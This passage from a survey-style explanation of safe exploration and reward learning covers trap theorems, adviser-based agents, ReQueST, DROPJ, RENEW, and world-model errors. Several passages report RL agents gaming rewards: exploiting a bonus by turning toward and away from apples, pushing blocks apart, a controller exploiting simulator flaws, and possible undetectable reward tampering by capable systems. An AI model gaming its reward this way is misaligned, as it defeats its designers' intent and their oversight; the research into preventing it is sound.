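ReQueST uses similar bonuses without this danger when it trains its reward model, because the trajectories it shows to a person are hypothetical. The bonuses favour trajectories on which several reward models disagree, or which differ from earlier ones. But a world model can't learn about the bank from imaginary trips.

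### Traps and the limits of learning alone

Better exploration rules can reduce accidents. But in an unknown environment that may contain irreversible dangers, no rule can guarantee both safety and eventual good performance unless the agent has some outside knowledge.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why with a small example. In one world, action *a* earns a reward of 1 each time, and action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, because everything it observes before acting fits both equally well.

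Researchers measure the damage as *regret*, the difference between the reward that the best policy would earn and the reward that the agent earns. Suppose the agent's first action is *a* with probability $p$. Over $T$ steps, its expected regret is about $(1-p)T$ in the first world and $pT$ in the second, so for any $p$ it is at least about $T/2$ in one of them. An agent that learns well has regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. No agent can do this in both worlds, and Kosoy calls a state that makes it impossible a *trap*.

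Planning doesn't help in this example, because a world model with no record of either action has nothing to base a prediction on. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and group the ways around it into three: assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it knowledge in advance, or let it ask for help. Simulator experiments use the first approach, since a reset undoes any fall. *DOPE* uses the second, since it starts from a policy that the designers already know is safe.

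Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider a much weaker standard in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if it eventually acts as well as possible from whatever state it is then in. Kosoy's two worlds don't prevent an agent from meeting this standard. Even a robot permanently stuck in the ditch meets it, because nothing the robot could do would earn more reward.

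Cohen and colleagues prove that even this standard is dangerous if the agent must meet it in every environment a computer program could describe. With probability 1, such an agent will end up either destroyed or incapacitated, unless its real environment offers a way to earn close to the maximum reward forever. An incapacitated agent is, roughly, one that never again has a recognizable opportunity to destroy itself, such as a robot locked in a shed.

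The proof rests on the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose the robot has driven at full speed towards the ditch $n$ times, earned little, and decided never to do it again. A second environment could be identical to the real one up to that point, but give the maximum reward for ever after one more attempt. All the robot's evidence fits this environment too. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in both, so it must make attempt $n+1$. The same reasoning applies after every later attempt, so the robot repeats the drive infinitely often, along with everything else it is able to do in situations that keep recurring.

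If each attempt has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving $N$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000, and it falls towards zero as the number of attempts grows.

One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, but he never did, so he could never be certain that he wasn't missing something wonderful.

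The theorem covers infinite time and an enormous range of possible environments, and it doesn't specify how soon the disaster comes. Designers can also drop the requirement of asymptotic optimality. A planner that only maximizes predicted reward doesn't meet that requirement, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But such a planner may take a long detour forever because it never learns that a bridge would hold its weight.

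Cohen and colleagues describe a more careful way to stop exploring. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible environment and explores only when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 after that, with an even chance that it never switches. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, so it is worthwhile. If it fails at step 100, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so a sensible agent stops. But the agent's caution depends on its starting probabilities. If these give the ditch too small a chance of being deadly, the agent will drive in, so the designers have to supply some of the knowledge that keeps it safe.

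### Asking somebody who knows

Kosoy's solution is delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can either act for itself at each step or hand the step to an adviser. The adviser's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent observes both the action and the result.

The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes how the world responds to actions and how the adviser behaves. It picks one at random, in proportion to how strongly it believes each, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before picking again. Before every action, it checks whether any hypothesis it has not yet ruled out implies that the adviser would never take that action in the current state. If so, the agent delegates to the adviser.

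In every state, the adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and it must have at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action. Kosoy needs the second requirement because the agent only learns which actions are safe by seeing the adviser take them. If the person who helps the parcel robot always avoids the bridge, the robot will never be sure that the bridge is safe.

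The adviser doesn't otherwise have to be skilled. Someone who chose at random among the safe actions would be good enough, although the agent would perform badly if it always delegated to such a person. The agent needs help less often as it plans for a longer future. If the effective time horizon grows 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations grows only tenfold. The bound on total regret grows a thousandfold, so the bound on loss as a share of the possible reward falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

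Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent called Mentee, which hands over to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs its help. Its safety depends on the mentor being trustworthy. They also point out that a mentor can be safe without being able to recognize every danger, since people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because these are complicated and unfamiliar.

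Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, called both of Kosoy's requirements unrealistic for a human adviser, though he expected Kosoy to relax them in later work. Even a careful driver makes occasional mistakes. Kosoy replied that a better version would guarantee only a low rate of falling into traps, as long as the agent's behaviour stayed close to the adviser's. Shah also asked whether the method was any safer than having a person review every action, or just achieved the same thing with less human effort. Kosoy said the existing version was more or less the latter, with a rather conservative reviewer.

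Another difficulty is that Kosoy's proof covers only environments with a finite number of states. A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so it has to judge when a new situation is similar enough to an old one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They find that this assumption isn't enough in general. Even if the mentor is perfectly safe, in the worst case an agent either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often while the total extra risk it adds shrinks towards zero.

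The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result to cover earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe. Their bound on regret grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If we ignore constants, the bound after a million steps is 100,000 when $n$ is 2 and about 530,000 when $n$ is 10. A state read from camera images may need dozens of numbers, so the guarantee would mean little until the robot had run for an extremely long time.

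An agent can also gather data for its world model by asking for help. It gets demonstrations in the situations where it is unsure, and if the adviser is good enough, the records contain no accidents. The world model still has no data from beyond the edge of the ditch. Kosoy's agent doesn't need that data, because it takes an action on its own only if it is confident that the adviser might take it too. An ordinary planner has no such rule, so the robot will drive over the edge if its world model predicts firm ground there and its reward model scores that ground well.

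## Learning which states are unsafe without visiting them

A planner steers around the ditch only if the reward model gives ditches a low score. The second condition of the case for planning therefore requires a reward model that recognises unsafe states nobody has visited. The usual training method can't produce one, because it relies on a person watching the agent act and scoring what it did. As Leike and Reddy point out, the agent then has to reach an unsafe state before anyone can give feedback on it.

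ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", collects people's judgements of events that never happened. In the post *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues compare this to human imagination, which lets people learn about a danger without exposing themselves to it.

### The ReQueST algorithm

Reddy and colleagues assume that the user can tell good states from unsafe ones but that each question to the user is expensive. The algorithm starts with a world model, a model of the states in which episodes begin, and a few imperfect demonstrations that the user has already labelled. It then repeats these steps:

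1. Generate four hypothetical trajectories, each designed to expose a different kind of error in the reward model.
2. Show them to the user, who labels every transition good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Retrain the reward model on all the labels collected so far.

When the user is satisfied with the reward model, a planner takes control of the real agent.

The reward model is an ensemble of $m$ neural networks that classify transitions. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, network $i$ gives each label $c$ a probability $p_{\theta_i}(c \mid s,a,s')$. The algorithm averages these probabilities over the ensemble and converts the result into a reward:

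$$\hat{R}(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} p_\theta(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c, \qquad p_\theta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{\theta_i}$$

Here $R_c$ is a fixed reward that the designers choose for each label. Suppose the ensemble predicts that a step has an 80 per cent chance of being good and a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. With rewards of +1 for good and −10 for unsafe, as in the navigation task, the step scores 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. A planner would choose to stand still instead, so even a 20 per cent chance of danger can change its choice.

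Reddy and colleagues used four networks. All four trained on the same data, and they differed only in their random starting points.

### Four kinds of question

Ideally, ReQueST would show the user the trajectory whose labels most improve the agent's later behaviour. Finding that trajectory is impractical because it would require working out how the best policy changes after every possible answer, so ReQueST uses four simpler objectives instead.

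The first objective looks for trajectories on which the networks disagree:

$$J_u(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{k=1}^{|\tau|} \delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_i}^{(k)}\,\|\,p_\theta^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory of $|\tau|$ transitions, and $\delta_k$ is the networks' disagreement about transition $k$. Network $i$ assigns the three labels for that transition the probabilities $p_{\theta_i}^{(k)}$, and the ensemble's average is $p_\theta^{(k)}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one network's probabilities are from that average. Suppose the trajectory shows the parcel robot with one wheel over the edge of the ditch. Two networks assign a 90 per cent probability to unsafe and 10 per cent to neutral, and the other two do the reverse. Each network's divergence from the fifty-fifty average is then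 about 0.37, so the user is likely to see this picture. If all four networks assign fifty-fifty, the divergence is zero, so uncertainty that the networks share does not count as disagreement.

It also misses errors that all the networks share. Four networks that have seen only safe driving may all be confident that the ditch is harmless. The other objectives give the user a chance to correct such errors:

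$$J_+(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a,s')\in\tau}\hat{R}(s,a,s'), \qquad J_-(\tau) = -J_+(\tau)$$

$J_+$ searches for trajectories with the highest predicted reward. If the reward model mistakenly scores the bottom of the ditch as a delivery point, $J_+$ will produce a trajectory that goes there, and the user can label it unsafe. Researchers call pursuing such mistaken rewards *reward hacking*, and here it happens before the planner controls anything.

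$J_-$ minimises predicted reward. Ordinary driving contains few examples of danger, so $J_-$ adds more of the kinds that the reward model already partly recognises. It also lets the user check whether the model correctly identifies unsafe states.

The last objective looks for trajectories unlike those the user has already labelled:

$$J_n(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\tau'\in\mathcal{D}} d(\tau,\tau'), \qquad d(\tau,\tau') = -\frac{1}{|\tau||\tau'|}\sum_{x\in\tau,\;y\in\tau'} e^{-\|f(x)-f(y)\|}$$

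$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled trajectories and $f$ is the encoder that turns a state into a latent state. Two identical states contribute −1 to the sum, and two very different ones contribute almost 0. This objective ignores predicted reward, so it can uncover a danger that no network in the ensemble predicts. It is most useful early on, when the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are poor.

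| Objective | Error it can expose | What it produced in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, $J_u$ | The networks contradict one another | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High reward, $J_+$ | The reward model scores a bad state well | The car drives down the road and takes a turn |
| Low reward, $J_-$ | The reward model has seen too few unsafe states, or misjudges what is unsafe | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
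| Novelty, $J_n$ | The labelled data leave out whole kinds of situation | The car stands still |

The novelty clip showed the car standing still because nearly all the training data showed it moving. The clip was new to the reward model but gave it little information about danger.

These trajectories also let the user inspect the reward model. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the user stop when the high-reward clips look good, the low-reward clips look bad, and the uncertain clips are hard for a person to judge too. This is safer than deploying the agent to find out what it has learned, but it can't reveal a danger that doesn't appear in any trajectory from the four searches.

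### Informative questions and realistic ones

A search for the most informative trajectory may find one that makes no sense. ReQueST therefore adds a term for realism:

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$$

$J$ is one of the four objectives, and $p_\phi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the world model and the model of starting states. A higher $\lambda$ makes the search favour trajectories that could plausibly happen. When $\lambda$ is 0, the trajectory can jump from one place to any other. Reddy and colleagues use $\lambda = \infty$ to denote shooting, in which the world model predicts every state after the first.

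The best setting of $\lambda$ depended on the task. In navigation, $\lambda = 0$ was essential because each question covered only one step from the starting position. The agent could move at most 0.01 per step on a map with sides of length 1, so no realistic question could show the trap in the opposite corner. In Car Racing, where free jumps produced incomprehensible clips, $\lambda = \infty$ worked best.

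The third test was image classification, with no planning involved. The ordinary training examples covered only the digits 5 to 9, but the classifier was tested on 0 to 4. ReQueST compensated by generating images for the user to label, and an intermediate $\lambda$ worked best. However, the network that generated the images had been trained on all ten digits, so it could already produce a 3. A world model trained without anything like a ditch in its data may be unable to generate one for the user to judge.

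### The trap in the far corner

Reddy and colleagues tested safe exploration on the navigation task. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner of the map, near the goal. In the final test it started in the upper right corner, next to the trap, and had to go around the trap to reach the goal. A program simulated the user and labelled each position as inside the goal, inside the trap or outside both.

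The researchers compared ReQueST with two methods that used the same simulated user but could ask only about real trajectories beginning at the training start state. One method collected these trajectories with a planner that maximised the current predicted reward, and the other moved at random. Neither was likely to reach the trap.

The starting demonstrations led from the lower left corner to the goal, a little further up and to the right. From these, the reward model wrongly predicted high rewards for positions even further up and to the right. ReQueST's first high-reward questions therefore came from the upper right corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral. After a few more questions, the high-reward ones came from the goal and the low-reward ones from the trap. The uncertain ones came from the boundaries of these two regions, which helped the reward model learn the regions'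 exact shapes.

By the end, ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state in the test data as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. The other two methods recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents crashed about 75 per cent of the time and never reached the goal. These results come from three runs with different random seeds. ReQueST's agent succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time, according to a chart in Leike and Reddy's post, so it sometimes avoided the trap without reaching the goal.

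However, the task was unusually easy. The agent planned with the hand-written world model, so the zero crash rate does not test planning with a learned one. Each question was about a single position on a flat map, and the simulated user never made a mistake. When Reddy and colleagues replaced the four objectives with random positions across the whole map, the reward model still learned, but more slowly. Much of the advantage came from being able to ask about any position. A robot with a camera has far too many possible images to cover this way.

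ReQueST's advantage also depended on the change of starting position. When the agent started the test in the same corner as in training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Labels on real trajectories are more useful if the agent will keep seeing the same states, but hypothetical trajectories are worth the effort when the agent may later encounter something missing from its data. The latter case matters most for safety.

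### Learning from images of a road

Car Racing is a harder test because the world model is learned and the states are images. An encoder compresses each image to 32 numbers, which the reward model takes as input along with the world model's memory of earlier images. Each hypothetical trajectory starts from a real recorded state and lasts 50 steps.

ReQueST's agent earned more reward than agents trained on real trajectories. Leike and Reddy's chart shows a peak of almost 1,700, while the alternatives stayed below 1,000. ReQueST also did significantly better than a version whose questions were about random simulated driving. Random driving reveals little about what a person wants from a car, so the choice of questions mattered much more here than on the flat map.

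The researchers removed one objective at a time to find out which contributed most. In Car Racing, removing the low-reward questions hurt performance most. The car rarely leaves the road unless somebody deliberately looks for such trajectories, so without these questions the reward model saw too few examples of grass. In navigation, only removing the uncertainty questions hurt performance. No single objective was best in every task, and designers may not know in advance which one their task needs.

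The Car Racing result is weaker evidence about safety than the navigation result because the researchers measured total reward, which combines a bonus for new stretches of road with a smaller penalty for grass. A car can raise this total by driving faster even if it still leaves the road fairly often. A simulated user also recognised the grass in these images, so it remained unclear whether people could do the same.

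### Replacing the simulated user with people

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST in a three-dimensional arena using only human data. The agent sees the arena in first-person images of 96 by 72 pixels. It has to eat two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls, and a fall ends the episode. The researchers built three sizes of arena, and the smaller ones left less room between the apples and the edge.

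To collect data for the world model, twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering the agent around the arena, with instructions to explore it thoroughly and not to fall off. This produced 15,000 trajectories and about ten million frames. Collecting data for the reward model took only ten more hours. A contractor watched imagined clips of 50 frames, each less than a second of simulated time, and drew a curve for each clip to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. These *reward sketches* carry more information than three labels, because the curve can rise gradually as the agent approaches an apple.

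The first 500 clips showed random actions. For the next 200, the researchers used two of ReQueST's four objectives, searching for trajectories with very high or very low predicted reward.

In the cliff-edge arenas, ReQueST produced a competent agent with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than the model-free agent had. All the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes by contractors at the controls. The finished agent fell very rarely. It ate two of the three apples on average, while the model-free agent ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes, so staying on the platform took some skill.

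The most important test checked whether the models had learned about the edge from the contractors' occasional recorded falls. Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, trained a new world model on the rest, collected new sketches of its clips and trained new reward models. The agent's safety did not change significantly. This supports the second condition much more strongly than the navigation result does, because here the world model was learned, the judgements came from people, and neither model had any record of a fall.

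In a second version of the arena, the danger was two red blocks on the floor. The distance between them determined a model-free agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and it ate almost no apples. ReQueST's agent got its rewards from the sketches, in which contractors had marked any approach to a block as bad. It was the only agent that could do the task, although it had more safety violations here than in the cliff-edge arenas. The blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

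Labels worked less well when contractors could only mark frames as good, unsafe or neutral, as in the original ReQueST, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success.

Rahtz and colleagues traced the agent's remaining failures by looking at the plans it had rejected. In one case the agent turned its back on an apple in plain view. It had simulated a path to the apple, but the reward model hadn't responded to it. They found three main causes:

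- **Poor predictions.** Apples shimmered in and out of existence as the simulated agent moved, and over long sequences the scene could dissolve into a jumble of colours.
- **Errors in the reward model.** Predicted rewards fluctuated with the flickering images, or failed to rise as the agent approached an apple.
- **A flaw in a hand-written bonus.** The sketches rewarded closeness to apples, so the researchers added a bonus for eating one. It took effect when the predicted reward rose high and then suddenly dropped. The agent found that it could walk up to an apple, turn sharply away and turn back to collect the bonus again.

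The researchers suspected that the poor predictions also caused many of the errors in the reward model. Their tests suggested that the world model's improvement levelled off at around 100,000 trajectories, and even the model trained on that many still produced images in which apples were blurred or vanished. The benefit of more sketches levelled off at about 250.

The researchers chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the arena itself, because the model's error on held-out sketches poorly predicted how well the agent performed. The count of training falls doesn't include these trials. Ideally, they would have tested the agents inside the world model, but its predictions did not stay coherent for a whole episode. Trials like these would be difficult to repeat outside a simulator, so a company training a physical robot would need another way to tell when the reward model was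 ready.

### What a person can judge from a clip

The contractors were told to give the lowest score as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, so they did not have to recognise a fall to mark the edge as dangerous. This also meant the agent did not need records of falls, because careful explorers had seen the approach to the edge many times.

Kazantzidis and colleagues give similar advice for places with catastrophic states, such as a cliff. They recommend treating states near the cliff as unsafe, since a person can observe these under controlled conditions. For the parcel robot, this means labelling a strip of grass beside the ditch as unsafe.

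Such a safety margin works only if recognisable warning signs come before the danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens and is lost an instant later, so there is no near-accident to label. They suggest practising with plastic cups, in the hope that what the world model learns will carry over. A margin can also hinder the agent when the danger lies on the route to the goal, as the red blocks did.

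People must also be able to recognise the danger. Rahtz and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for most current tasks but doubt it will remain so, because a more capable system might tamper with its own reward in a way no observer could spot. Reddy and colleagues note that some consequences are slow to appear, so nobody can tell from a short clip whether a public transit system or a course of drug treatment will turn out well. Both groups point to research on helping people evaluate behaviour they could not judge unaided.

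The form of the question affects what people's answers teach. Kazantzidis and colleagues' 2026 method, DROPJ, shows a person two imagined clips and asks whether each is safe. If both are safe, it also asks which is better. The training then treats the two kinds of judgement differently. In the usual model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers the first clip depends on the difference between the clips' total rewards, $\Delta$:

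$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

When both clips are safe and the person prefers the first, DROPJ sets the target probability to 0.75, which the reward model reaches when the two clips' scores differ by about 1.1. When the first clip is safe and the second is unsafe, the target is 1, which no finite difference can reach, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The reward model therefore learns a larger gap between safe and unsafe than between slow and fast.

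In Car Racing with real users, the car spent significantly less time on the grass with DROPJ than with plain preferences. It slowed down for bends and covered less ground. Plain preferences improved the car's performance but had no clear effect on safety. A person who prefers one clip to another doesn't reveal whether the worse clip was slow or dangerous unless asked. However, when both clips are unsafe, DROPJ sets the target to 0.5, so it treats brushing the grass as just as bad as driving far into it.

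DROPJ also gets its clips from the user, who spends about five minutes driving inside the world model and deliberately visits unsafe states. On the same task, ReQueST's search took more than three minutes to produce each 50-step clip, so collecting the 75 clips for its best reward model took about four hours. The clips from human driving were more varied. With the same three labels, they led to somewhat higher reward, though the evidence for that difference was weak, and they made no difference to the time spent on grass. A person can therefore produce informative trajectories much faster than the search, but the safety improvement came from asking about safety directly.

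Human errors do the most harm when they concern the few clips that show danger. Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the answers. When they corrupted 60 per cent of the answers to questions in which both cars stayed on the road, DROPJ's car lost some reward but still kept off the grass. For questions that involved an unsafe state, it could tolerate only about 10 per cent wrong answers, and its performance collapsed beyond 15 per cent.

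A reward model can also learn the wrong rule from correct labels. The car coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both. They concluded that the reward model had probably learned to associate grey with safe and green with unsafe. Similarly, if the parcel robot's reward model were trained on pictures of a muddy ditch, it might not recognise the same ditch full of snow.

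People can compare outcomes described by numbers instead of images. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes EARS, a method that does this without a world model. Two language models, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, first agree on a short list of measurable features. For a pandemic policy, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the lockdown. EARS then makes up pairs of outcomes by choosing a total for each feature, and a labeller says which outcome in each pair is better. It learns how much weight to give each feature from these answers.

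Outcomes of this kind can't be blurred, and they take no effort to generate. In tests on pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving, EARS produced rewards closer to the intended ones than a language model did when asked to write the reward function directly. But the labels came from a known reward function or from a language model, so the experiments don't show how well people would judge such comparisons. People can also express preferences only about the listed features, so if distance from the ditch isn't listed, their answers can't teach the robot to avoid the ditch.

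### When the picture of the danger is wrong

A person who labels a clip judges only what the clip shows. In the earlier example, the world model wrongly represents the bank beside the ditch as firm ground, so it generates a clip of the robot rolling smoothly across. The person sees a quick, safe delivery and labels it good. That label is correct for the clip, and the reward model learns it correctly, but the robot will still end up in the ditch. More labels of the same kind won't reveal the error.

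*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) shows that labels can make matters worse by rewarding the agent for relying on an error in the world model. In its example, one imagined path through a maze reaches the goal in seven steps, and another takes three because it passes through a wall. A person asked which path does the task better may choose the shorter one.

ReQueST's realism term does not protect against this, because the world model itself calculates how plausible a trajectory is. If the model assigns a high probability to the bank being firm, a trajectory across the bank counts as realistic, and a higher $\lambda$ makes that trajectory more likely to appear among the questions.

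A world model can also predict hazards that aren't there. When the red blocks were out of view at the start of an episode, Rahtz and colleagues' model predicted them in arbitrary positions. The researchers changed the agent's starting positions so that the first image was more likely to show the blocks. An imaginary hazard leads to a detour, which is usually less serious than failing to predict a real hazard, but it can also block the only safe path.

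Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to sketch a score of 0 when a clip was too blurred to tell what was happening, the same score as for an agent looking at a wall. The lowest score, for an agent too close to the edge, was −10. Scoring blurred clips as 0 was sensible for training an agent to find apples, since a blurred image usually meant nothing. But a world model without data on falls may produce a blurred image exactly when the agent goes over the edge, and the fall would then count as harmless. This was less of a problem in the arena because approaching the edge already received low scores. Where a danger has no visible approach, it would be safer to give unreadable images a negative score.

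A reward model that reads latent states can only distinguish what the encoder has kept, so some errors arise before anyone sees a clip. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines this problem in *safety filters*, which check each proposed action and reject those that look dangerous. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike. An encoder that discards the faint line where the grass ends would cause this problem for the parcel robot, however carefully people had labelled the images. The paper compares three designs. The one with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the least overlap between safe and unsafe states, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions.

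Many such filters learn to recognise failure from recordings of failures. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a classifier that marks latent states as failures, and a safety analysis inside the world model that then finds which states lead to them. The filters compared in *When World Models Lie* (2026) learned from a set of successes and failures. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that even when the data includes real failures, a world model can hallucinate in unfamiliar situations, and filters based on it may then miss dangers they had learned to recognise.

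Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose instead asking people which of two imagined events looks more physically realistic. In the maze example, a person would reject the path through the wall. The answers train the world model rather than the reward model. Their method, RENEW, asks about transitions where several copies of the world model disagree. With 1,600 answers, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in a ten-by-ten maze from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. Spreading the same number of questions evenly across the maze raised the share to 93.2 per cent.

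However, a world model trained from scratch needed around a million judgements of realism to match what it could learn from 1,000 recorded transitions, and those judgements came from a program that knew the true outcome. A person can see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim their method at such obvious errors. But a clip of the robot stopping on wet grass in two metres looks as realistic as one of it stopping in three, so a person's judgements may not show whether it would stop before a ditch two and a half metres away.

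## Errors in the world model and the planner's attraction to them

The third condition is that the world model is accurate for the plans the planner considers. The model's errors tend to be largest for long and unfamiliar plans, and choosing the plan with the highest score favours plans that these errors make look better than they are.

### How small errors grow

After the first step, each prediction in a rollout starts from a slightly wrong state and adds a new error. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and suppose that when the model starts from two slightly different states, one step makes the gap between them at most $L$ times as large. The error $e_k$ after $k$ steps then satisfies

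$$e_k \le L\,e_{k-1} + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}$$

or $k\varepsilon$ if $L$ is exactly 1. With an error of one centimetre per step, a 50-step rollout can be off by at most 10 centimetres if $L$ is 0.9, by 50 centimetres if $L$ is 1, and by 11.6 metres if $L$ is 1.1.

$L$ depends on the situation. A robot rolling along a rut drifts back to the middle, so small differences shrink. They grow when one wheel is on the lip of the ditch, where a centimetre can decide whether the robot falls. Predictions can therefore get worse fastest where the user most needs them to be right.

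These figures are upper limits, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But a model that underestimates how far the wheels slip errs in the same direction at every step. Replanning from each new observation limits the damage, but it doesn't help if a bad prediction about step 20 has already led the robot to take a first action it can't recover from.

A model makes larger errors further from its training data. Training fits the model to the recorded data, and elsewhere its predictions depend on how the network extends the pattern. Suppose the parcel robot slows by 1 metre per second every second when it brakes on wet grass, so its stopping distance is $v^2/2$ metres at a speed of $v$ metres per second. The records cover only speeds between 0.5 and 1, and a simple model fits a straight line through the two ends of that range. Within the range, the line is never wrong by more than about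 3 centimetres. At 3 metres per second, it predicts that the robot will stop in 2 metres, when it needs 4.5. A careful driver would never have gone fast enough to record the data that would correct this error, so the planner would treat approaching a ditch 3 metres ahead at full speed as safe.

### Why the winning plan looks better than it is

Each plan's score is its true value plus an error. Even if the errors average zero across all plans, the chosen plan's error is positive on average, because the planner is more likely to choose a plan whose error is positive.

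Suppose the planner compares equally good plans whose scores have independent errors drawn from the same normal distribution. With 10 plans, the highest score exceeds that plan's true value by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With 100 plans the excess is about 2.5 standard deviations, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

If the plans are equally good, the only harm is a disappointing result. The danger arises when some plans have larger errors than others. Suppose the robot can choose among detours over familiar grass, each with a true value of 2 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. It can also choose among routes over an unfamiliar bank that ends in the ditch. Each of these routes has a true value of −6 and, because the model has no data about the bank, an error with a standard deviation of 4.

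| Plans of each kind | Average score of the best detour | Average score of the best bank route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 7.0 |

The robot usually takes a detour with ten plans of each kind, but usually goes over the bank with a hundred. The world model is the same in every row, so here a more thorough search makes the robot less safe. In practice, a wider search also finds plans that are actually better, and which effect is larger depends on how much worse the model's errors are on unfamiliar ground.

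A check that simply passes or rejects each plan has a similar problem. Suppose the search produces 500 plans that are tempting but unsafe, and the check wrongly passes each one with a probability of 1 per cent. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

Suppose a search for a delivery plan includes 500 unsafe candidates, and the safety check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly passing each one, independently of the others. On average, five get through, and the chance that at least one does is 99.3 per cent. If those plans have shorter predicted delivery times than the safe plans, the planner will choose one of them. To reduce the 99.3 per cent to 1 per cent, the check would have to wrongly pass only about one unsafe plan in 50,000. The planner runs a new search at every step, so the risk recurs each time.

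Real errors are correlated because a single model makes all the predictions. Two plans that cross the same part of the bank are affected by the same model errors there. Suppose the 500 plans form 50 groups of ten, and the check always passes or rejects a whole group. The chance of at least one false pass falls to about 39 per cent. If all 500 plans pass or fail together, it falls to 1 per cent. But the average number of false passes is still five, because in that 1 per cent of cases the check passes all 500 unsafe plans. Planning again is then unlikely to help, since the next search uses the same faulty model.

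Correlation between errors also reduces the normal-error figures. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the winner's average excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 1,000 plans has an average excess of 1.6 standard deviations instead of 3.2. The shared part of the error moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which of these plans wins, but it can affect how they compare with a plan outside the group. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that the whole bank is firm, it scores every route over the bank too high relative to standing still.

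### Model exploitation in experiments

*Model exploitation* means choosing a plan because the world model or reward model wrongly gives it a high score. A well-known early example is in Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models* (which shares its title with the later survey). They trained a controller inside a learned version of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from forming fireballs, but these did not work in the real game. The controller was a trained policy, but its training searched for high scores in the model much as a planner does.

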